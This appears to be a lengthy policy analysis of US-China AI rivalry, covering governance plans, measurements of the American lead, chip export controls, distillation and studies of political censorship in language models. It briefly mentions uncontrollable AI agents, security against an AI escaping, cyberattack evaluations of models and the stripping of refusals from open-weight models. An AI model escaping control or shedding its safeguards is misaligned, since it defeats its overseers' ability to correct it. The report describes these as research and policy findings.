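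China's plan is more cautious in tone and less detailed. The ministry calls for risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, emergency response and systems for tracing misuse. It does not name any weapon or dangerous capability, or set any thresholds. Just Security observes that the ministry also avoids naming the United States or any other country. A text that so many governments could accept was unlikely to cover the hardest cases in much detail.

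By late 2026 the two governments were naming some of the same dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks with China might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Xi's appeal in Shenzhen for human control addresses the danger of uncontrollable agents, but the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

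Both governments also want some control over the political content of AI output. The White House wants federal agencies to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". It also wants to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, and to have testers check Chinese models for CCP talking points. The Chinese rules on "core socialist values" reach much further because they apply to what the whole public may read, while the American purchasing rule covers only government purchases.

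### What other countries are offered

The White House offers chips, models, software and standards as a package to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In return, it expects allies to adopt American export controls. It threatens to use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule against allies that sell China products American companies may not sell there. The rule extends American controls to foreign goods that contain or depend on American technology. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds that the plan mostly treats partners as potential customers or as obstacles.

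Unlike the coalition of democracies that Amodei hopes for, this alliance includes monarchies without competitive national elections. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were among the nine partners that signed a declaration with the United States on 15 November 2026 to protect sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Money, energy and a place in the supply chain appear to matter more for membership than a country's political system. The argument that an American lead would spread democratic values is weaker if Washington does not ask its partners to hold them.

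China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs addresses poorer countries in particular. It calls AI an "international public good" and proposes joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and help with data centres. It attaches no political conditions but commits no money. It also asks everyone to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The ministry doesn't mention American chip controls, but they are the most obvious barrier, and Beijing would gain more than almost anyone if they were lifted.

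Some American politicians are suspicious of China's open-weight models. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls their release a deliberate strategy "to expand global dependence" and believes that China has begun to benefit from it. The committee compares the models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to small American carriers, which later cost billions of dollars to remove.

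The comparison with Huawei is useful but incomplete, because a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. Customers who depend on China for updates, cloud services or repairs are in a weaker position, and a company that pays for an American model on an American server can lose access overnight. The White House has recommended a similar strategy for the United States. It wants American open models to become global standards and notes their "geostrategic value". Each government thinks, probably correctly, that the other is trying to make the world dependent on it.

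### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

People who think both countries are racing to superintelligence usually cite American rhetoric and the ambitions of Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to build artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek talks about achieving AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and the technology analyst Paul Triolo argue instead that Beijing aims mainly to spread AI through the economy. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, disputes the idea of a single race in his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race*.

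American rhetoric is poor evidence about China, and since Trump renamed AI in September 2026 it has also been poor evidence about the United States. When he proposed the name "superintelligence" (SI) at the UN that month, he complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* ("Artificial intelligence", 2026). In Shenzhen he boasted that Americans "just invented SI". Foreign officials who take "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense may find that claim alarming.

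Alibaba's plan is better evidence, but only about Alibaba. A company that promises superintelligence may attract investors and engineers, whether or not it expects to succeed soon. The United States has a similar gap between company and government goals, with several companies openly pursuing AGI while the White House writes about ecosystems. This gap offers limited comfort, because the emphasis on robots in China's five-year plan would matter little if a Chinese company built a superintelligence.

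The harder disagreement is about why Chinese developers concentrate on cheap models, adoption and robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy, and Chan agrees. If policy is the main reason, more chips would mostly lead to more robots and cheaper services. If a chip shortage is the main reason, Chinese companies might turn to AGI as soon as they could get enough chips. Both explanations fit what these companies have done so far. China's chip programme may eventually give them more compute, and how they use it would help show which reason matters more.

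Nothing in the 2026 statements described here suggests that Beijing has turned towards AGI. The new five-year plan gives more weight to chips and robots, and Xi spent the year calling for shared rules, technical standards and human control. Silence about AGI is weak evidence, since a government with a secret project would also keep quiet. The domestic plans are stronger evidence because Beijing has attached money and numerical targets to them, and officials who neglected those targets to pursue a secret AGI programme would have to justify doing so.

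Overall, the documents suggest that Beijing has not ordered a race to superintelligence. They do not support the stronger claim that China doesn't care who leads, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 plan. They also don't show what Beijing would do if it became convinced that an American company was about to build superintelligence. Its preferences might matter most at that point, and it could reverse a policy of diffusion in a few weeks, though it could not build the necessary data centres that quickly.

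### What race rhetoric does

In the Action Plan, the White House uses talk of a race to argue for faster building permits, less regulation and an end to "radical climate dogma", most of which the Trump administration would have wanted anyway. Beijing, by contrast, has reason to play down the race. Chinese officials would deny that China was racing whether or not it was, because Americans who believed them would have less reason to support chip controls.

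Rhetoric can still change what the other side does. In the worked game between equals, a government that considers a catastrophe five times as bad as a win is good should pause only if it is at least 38 per cent confident that its rival will pause. If a few American speeches about dominance lower Beijing's confidence from 50 per cent to 30, Beijing should race, even though nobody has bought more chips. American officials may then take Beijing's change of course as proof that the speeches were right.

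Meetings could correct some of these misreadings, but they are hard to arrange. When Kuiken led a US-China Commission delegation to China in July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, he complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, told Reuters that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy and sees little to gain from letting executives speak to it candidly. Beijing's caution is understandable, because the commission's past reports have called for closer scrutiny of Chinese technology. But it also leaves the people who advise Congress on Chinese intentions more dependent on documents.

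In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House promised stricter enforcement of export controls and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. By December 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the United States was choosing between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, with a compromise the most likely result. Rhodium Group considers self-improving AI central to this debate. The Action Plan's introduction did not mention self-improving AI, so American policy may be moving closer to the race for superintelligence that critics said the United States was running all along.

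## Measurements of the American lead

Washington's choice between making deals with China and enforcing export controls depends partly on how large the American lead is and whether policy can change it. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead in AI models at four to nine months. The American advantage in compute is much larger, while Chinese companies lead in model downloads.

### The gap in months

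Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap between American and Chinese models on a given day by taking the best Chinese model so far and counting back to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

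In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This gap differs from the Chinese lag, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones. If OpenAI published the parameters of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would vanish without any improvement in Chinese models.

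Even converting the gap into months is imprecise. The open models were eight points behind on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would equal about seven months, not four. Methods give different results like these when progress comes in jumps, so a difference of two or three months between studies may mean very little.

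The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

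CAISI's overall scores also show what an eight-month lead can mean in practice. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning of models to well-known tests as standard across the industry, and says Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals. This is a good reason to trust secret tests more than the scores a company reports for its own models.

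The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025. AISI warned that these estimates did not predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps that April.

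The warning was sensible. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a newer model from Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained the power to run its own code on the target, which the best models managed about 20 times. Yet on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by the count of the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

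Reports from the autumn of 2026 give seemingly contradictory measures of the American lead. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported 47 points for the best Chinese model on another index and 65 for the best American one. Neither set of scores shows how many months separate the models. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a 3 per cent gap near the top of a scale can represent months of work. The second index had also recently changed its method. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the earlier version, on which GLM-5.3 was only three points behind Claude Opus 5. Because the method changed, the difference between that gap and the later 18-point gap does not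 show how much ground China lost.

| Comparison | Period | Chinese or open lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Everything since 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine tests | April 2026 | About 8 months | Other Chinese models |
| Best open and closed models, many tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Which country built the model |
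| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | All other skills |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | All other models |

Almost all of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release two Anthropic models because of safety and security concerns. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the cyber risk. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the true lead is larger than the published figures.

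### Chips, money and users

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the ratio at ten and estimates that this advantage is worth one to two years. The measured gap between models is shorter, so Chinese developers must be recovering some of the difference in other ways, such as by copying American models or learning from published research.

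Chinese companies also rent a great deal of compute in other countries, so an estimate that counts only chips inside China would miss some of the compute they use. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

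How far Chinese chips trail American ones depends on the task. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin performs 50,000 trillion. Matching one Rubin would take 25 Huawei chips in calculation speed, but only about five in memory speed and two in memory capacity. Running a trained model often depends more on memory than on calculation speed, so Huawei's chips are probably more competitive for that than for training. China also has to make enough of them without ASML's best chipmaking machines. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

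American companies plan to invest far more than Chinese companies, which are unlikely to earn enough profit to close the gap. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea expects China's AI industry to lose money until perhaps 2030, because the developers of over 1,100 language models are in a price war. China has an advantage in electricity, but it is of little use to developers without chips.

Talent is harder to count. Lea credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers who are good at fitting models to the hardware they have. Alexander replies that Chinese models use compute no more efficiently than American ones, and that most claims otherwise come from miscounting chips. Both could be right, since matching American efficiency with worse chips takes considerable skill.

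Chinese companies do best in adoption abroad, largely because their models are cheap. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A report by the Center for a New American Security found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter. Huxiu published the report in Chinese translation as *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) ("American report says China's advanced AI systems threaten US national security").

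The Chinese lead in downloads on Hugging Face is weaker evidence, because downloads are a poor measure of use. One download may serve a million customers or sit unused on a student's laptop, and download counts leave out the closed models that most American companies sell. Revenue, where the United States leads, has the opposite bias because it misses everyone who runs an open model for free, and no single figure combines the two measures fairly.

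### How the export controls changed

The October 2022 export rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so a designer could avoid the restrictions by slowing that connection. In October 2023 the Commerce Department switched to performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes that the department also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them.

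Renting chips abroad remained legal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of several American cloud companies. He said Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued that month, would have sorted importing countries into three tiers, but no administration enforced it.

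The Trump administration both tightened and loosened export controls. In March 2025 it added more than 50 Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, including six subsidiaries of the cloud company Inspur. China's foreign ministry objected that the list served to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises", as ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Few Chinese orders followed, possibly because Beijing would rather protect its own chipmakers. If so, offering China good American chips might not keep it dependent on them.

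On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule on renting advanced chips. Anyone supplying these chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or about 20 other restricted countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, but American companies that report what they do there are exempt. The rule does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

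The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator needs a licence, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Some operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Officials will decide case by case, so the rule's effect could range from a near-ban to extra paperwork, depending on how many licences they grant.

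A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would help it serve customers, but would be much less useful for training a flagship model, which needs many thousands of chips working together.

Enforcement of export controls matters as much as their wording. The Institute for Progress projected that the United States would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it has complied with the law.

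Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips legally in another country before the new rule took effect, rather than smuggled them.

### Distillation

Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips by distilling American models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The FBI and two other US agencies made a similar accusation that month, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture.

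Kyle Chan told VOA that blocking distillation would hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner than losing remote compute would, because they use other models' outputs to refine their own between big releases. Losing remote compute would hurt the long initial training runs for each new flagship model.

Blocking distillation works only if every leading company does it. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's, according to a Reuters report summarised in GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае* ("US restrictions and OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have slowed AI model development in China").

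The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for help with them, which leaves less for a copier to learn from. If so, a copied model can look closer to the frontier than it is.

### Whether the controls slowed China

The most direct evidence that controls are slowing Chinese AI companies comes from their release schedules. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. One person familiar with the company said capacity inside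 China could not make up the shortfall.

These claims come from anonymous sources, and most are forecasts. It is also unclear how much the new rule contributed to GLM-5.5's delay, because one of the sources blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and the rule took effect only on 19 November, when the model was nearly due.

Critics reply that controls make China self-reliant. Lea thinks Chinese companies are finding ways round the restrictions, and that their progress "casts doubt on the long-term stability of US technological supremacy" in AI. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips, which they might not have done if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

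Alexander doubts that selling chips would have prevented any of this, because Beijing has long wanted to make its own advanced technology and could buy Nvidia's chips while developing Chinese ones. He seems right that Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway. But a shortage gives a private company a stronger reason to rewrite its software for worse hardware than a national ambition does, so controls probably sped up the switch even if they did not cause it.

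The effect of US export controls on the American lead is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy Nvidia chips since 2022. The gap on Epoch AI's index was 14 months in May 2024 and has usually been much shorter since, while the controls have tightened. This could mean that the controls failed, or that China would have caught up completely without them. Chinese laboratories also did much of their training on American chips that they had stockpiled, smuggled or rented, so their progress is weak evidence of what a well-enforced ban would do. Beijing's own chip programme may take until the 2030s to succeed, so the controls could widen the lead for several years before they produce the self-sufficient Chinese chip industry that Jeffrey Ding warns about.

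The new rule may provide a better test, because it affects some companies more than others. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers. If those two fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2027, the cause is probably compute. If all four fall further behind the United States, better defences against distillation or faster American progress are more likely explanations. The comparison will still be imperfect, since the companies chose their own suppliers and have different strengths.

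### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic argues that a large lead would let American companies be careful. AISI describes a concrete version of this argument. If open models match today's closed ones in four to seven months, network defenders have that long to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. The time helps only if defenders can use the best closed models and act quickly.

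Alexander estimates how much safety laws would reduce the American lead. Laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. He estimates that two non-profit groups that run similar tests together spend about $20 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would raise that share to about 1 per cent, and he allows another 1 per cent for the next round of laws. The combined 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to 9.8-fold.

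If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, his estimate that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years can be used to convert such changes into time.

| Change in the American compute advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|
| From 10 times to 9.8 (2 per cent higher costs) | 3 to 6 days |
| From 10 times to 7.5 (a quarter of compute goes to safety research) | 1.5 to 3 months |
| From 10 times to 5 (costs double) | 4 to 7 months |
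| From 10 times to 2 (large sales of good chips to China) | 8 to 17 months |

The bottom row uses the Institute for Progress's estimate of what direct chip sales could do. Anyone who opposes the safety laws for fear of losing to China should therefore worry far more about chip sales. Alexander complains that some prominent opponents of the laws support the sales. He adds that safety rules might even lengthen the lead, because the security that stops an AI from escaping also stops spies from stealing it.

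Alexander's estimate holds up well for the laws he considers, which mostly require companies to test and disclose. It does not cover the case that worries Anthropic, in which a company finds that it cannot control its new model and has to stop until it can. A four-month halt delays the company by four months, however little its researchers are paid. If safety measures are as small a burden as Alexander thinks, a country does not need a large lead to adopt them, so the argument that a lead makes safety possible depends on measures that impose a large burden.

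American companies could use the country's lead for safety only if they slowed down together or the US government made them. In the rankings that put GLM-5.3 three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only two points behind Opus. If Anthropic had stopped for seven months, Chinese companies might only just have caught up with it, but OpenAI would have passed it long before then.

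## Studies of political values in AI models and of state use of AI

A lead in AI would spread a country's values only if its products reflected those values, or if governments used the products to impose them. Researchers have studied the first possibility by asking chatbots political questions, and the second by tracking how police forces use facial recognition.

### Rules on what models may say

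China's main content rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the measures ban output that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. They must also register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

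The regulator also audits models. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that one developer, Baichuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their filters. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, calls for developers to test their models on two banks of questions. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones, so a company can't comply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

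The American purchasing rule comes from Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. Suppliers can comply largely by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model. A company that doesn't want to maintain separate versions for the government and the public might offer the public the same model it adjusted for the government.

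### Which requests models refuse

Pan and Xu ran the most thorough peer-reviewed test of Chinese censorship in language models. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating nearly every question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

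The gap was far smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious overall. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that regulation causes the refusals, but its academic origins might also explain its openness. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

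Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a preprint, tested newer models with a neater design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and then changed only the city names and the name of the government. This table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused:

| Models | Activity in China | In a foreign country | In invented places |
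|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

General caution cannot explain the differences in the top row, since the requests are identical except for location. Moonshot's Kimi supplied a detailed plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The American models also refused more often when the activity was in China, perhaps because organising a petition in Beijing can get someone into trouble.

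The Chinese models also distinguished between expressing an opinion and organising other people:

| Chinese models' refusals | Opinion only | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 24% | 54% |
| Against the government | 42% | 66% |

The models were more likely to refuse to help organise support for the government than to help someone criticise it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left much criticism alone but removed posts that might bring crowds onto the streets. The models are less selective than the human censors, since they also refused 42 per cent of requests for criticism alone. Yet they can distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests rather than fulfil them, the three models that completed the task correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the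 time.

The broader claim that Chinese models are more politically restrictive has much less support. Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with refusals of other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large. The difference also disappears when the two most permissive American models are left out.

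Chinese models mainly protect the Chinese government and do much less to defend any general idea of how other countries should be run. A Chinese model will usually help an Indonesian with a political campaign in Jakarta, though less reliably than an American model will.

### Slant in the answers

A model can also answer every question and still favour one side. To look for this, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they then asked the same model what the writer of each description probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because answers to direct questions about opinions change with small changes in wording.

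Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, while American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. But models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Alibaba's model leaned more towards the United States and Europe than Baidu's did, possibly because Alibaba wants foreign customers. "American values" and "Chinese values" are therefore averages across companies with different aims, and could shift if a different company became dominant.

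CAISI ran a narrower test of how often models repeat the CCP's official narratives. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives as American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The rates are less alarming than the ratio suggests. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

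The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary's boast that "American AI dominates", so the test had a political purpose, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong. But CAISI counted only the CCP's narratives, so the result doesn't show whether American models repeat Washington's misleading claims.

A model's slant on war and peace may be unrelated to its country of origin. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, in *Hawkish AI?*, asked models to respond to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek was more hawkish than GPT-4o, but it resembled Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta as much as it resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.

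### Training data, deliberate training and language

A model's political slant can come from the text it learned from, later training meant to shape its behaviour, or the language of the prompt. Buyl and colleagues found that slant varied with both the prompt language and the developer's region, but they did not try to identify the causes.

The best evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages that overlapped with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6 per cent of the documents matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government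 or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking those sites.

Researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an American open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it described China as a democratic country.

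Commercial American models behave as if they were trained on similar material. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, and human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to Beijing 75 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the judges were evenly split. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 73 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for GPT-4o, so the more capable model was no less affected. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, American models tended to praise a government more in its own language if that government controlled the press.

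These comparisons are correlations, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text their models were trained on. Chinese speakers might also write more warmly about China without any state influence. Still, the training experiment shows that state-published text can influence a model's answers. A government can influence a rival's models this way without a lead in AI, by publishing a great deal of free text while newspapers elsewhere put theirs behind paywalls.

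Deliberate training is easier to see in DeepSeek. Its V3 model gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52 per cent of the time in December 2024, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, did so 30 per cent of the time. A later version of R1 gave more stock replies that read like statements from Party officials. The base model's training data can't explain the change, because both models shared it. Training R1 to reason is unlikely to have produced the official phrasing, though it might have altered some answers by accident.

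Developers also have an incentive to teach models the official view. Chinese companies advertise their scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two standard Chinese tests of AI ability that include questions on the country's political system (China Media Project, *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty*, 2025).

The effect of language depends on what researchers count. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models was larger. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a large language effect in that Chinese model, which agreed with about 26 per cent of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used more questions than it did for DeepSeek, so the two models' scores aren't comparable. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers three Chinese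 chatbots and around 30 topics, reports almost identical censorship in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest one reason why such tests disagree. The Chinese models refused requests about China more often than requests about foreign countries, by 62 percentage points in English and only about 20 in Chinese. But in Chinese, 23 per cent of their political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. A test that counts only refusals would therefore make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

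Other governments' influence is visible too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer when users asked in Russian about political figures. Some apparent refusals occurred only because a model lacked information about the person.

### Removing the bias from open-weight models

Developers quickly learned to remove the refusals from DeepSeek's open-weight models, but removing the political slant is harder. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that "uncensored" versions answered questions the original models refused, but often still gave the Chinese government's official line.

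They tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, its model once replied that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims, builds on DeepSeek. Asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", it said that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

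A Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence paid for the study, and the testers usually asked each question only three times. These examples therefore show that the slant can survive retraining, but not how often users would encounter it, and some users, such as a bank that uses Qwen to sort invoices, may never do so.

A model's sources can affect its answers as much as its training does. The downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking repeated official positions on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to the same questions and cited groups such as Human Rights Watch. On other topics, it began replies based on foreign sources but stopped partway through.

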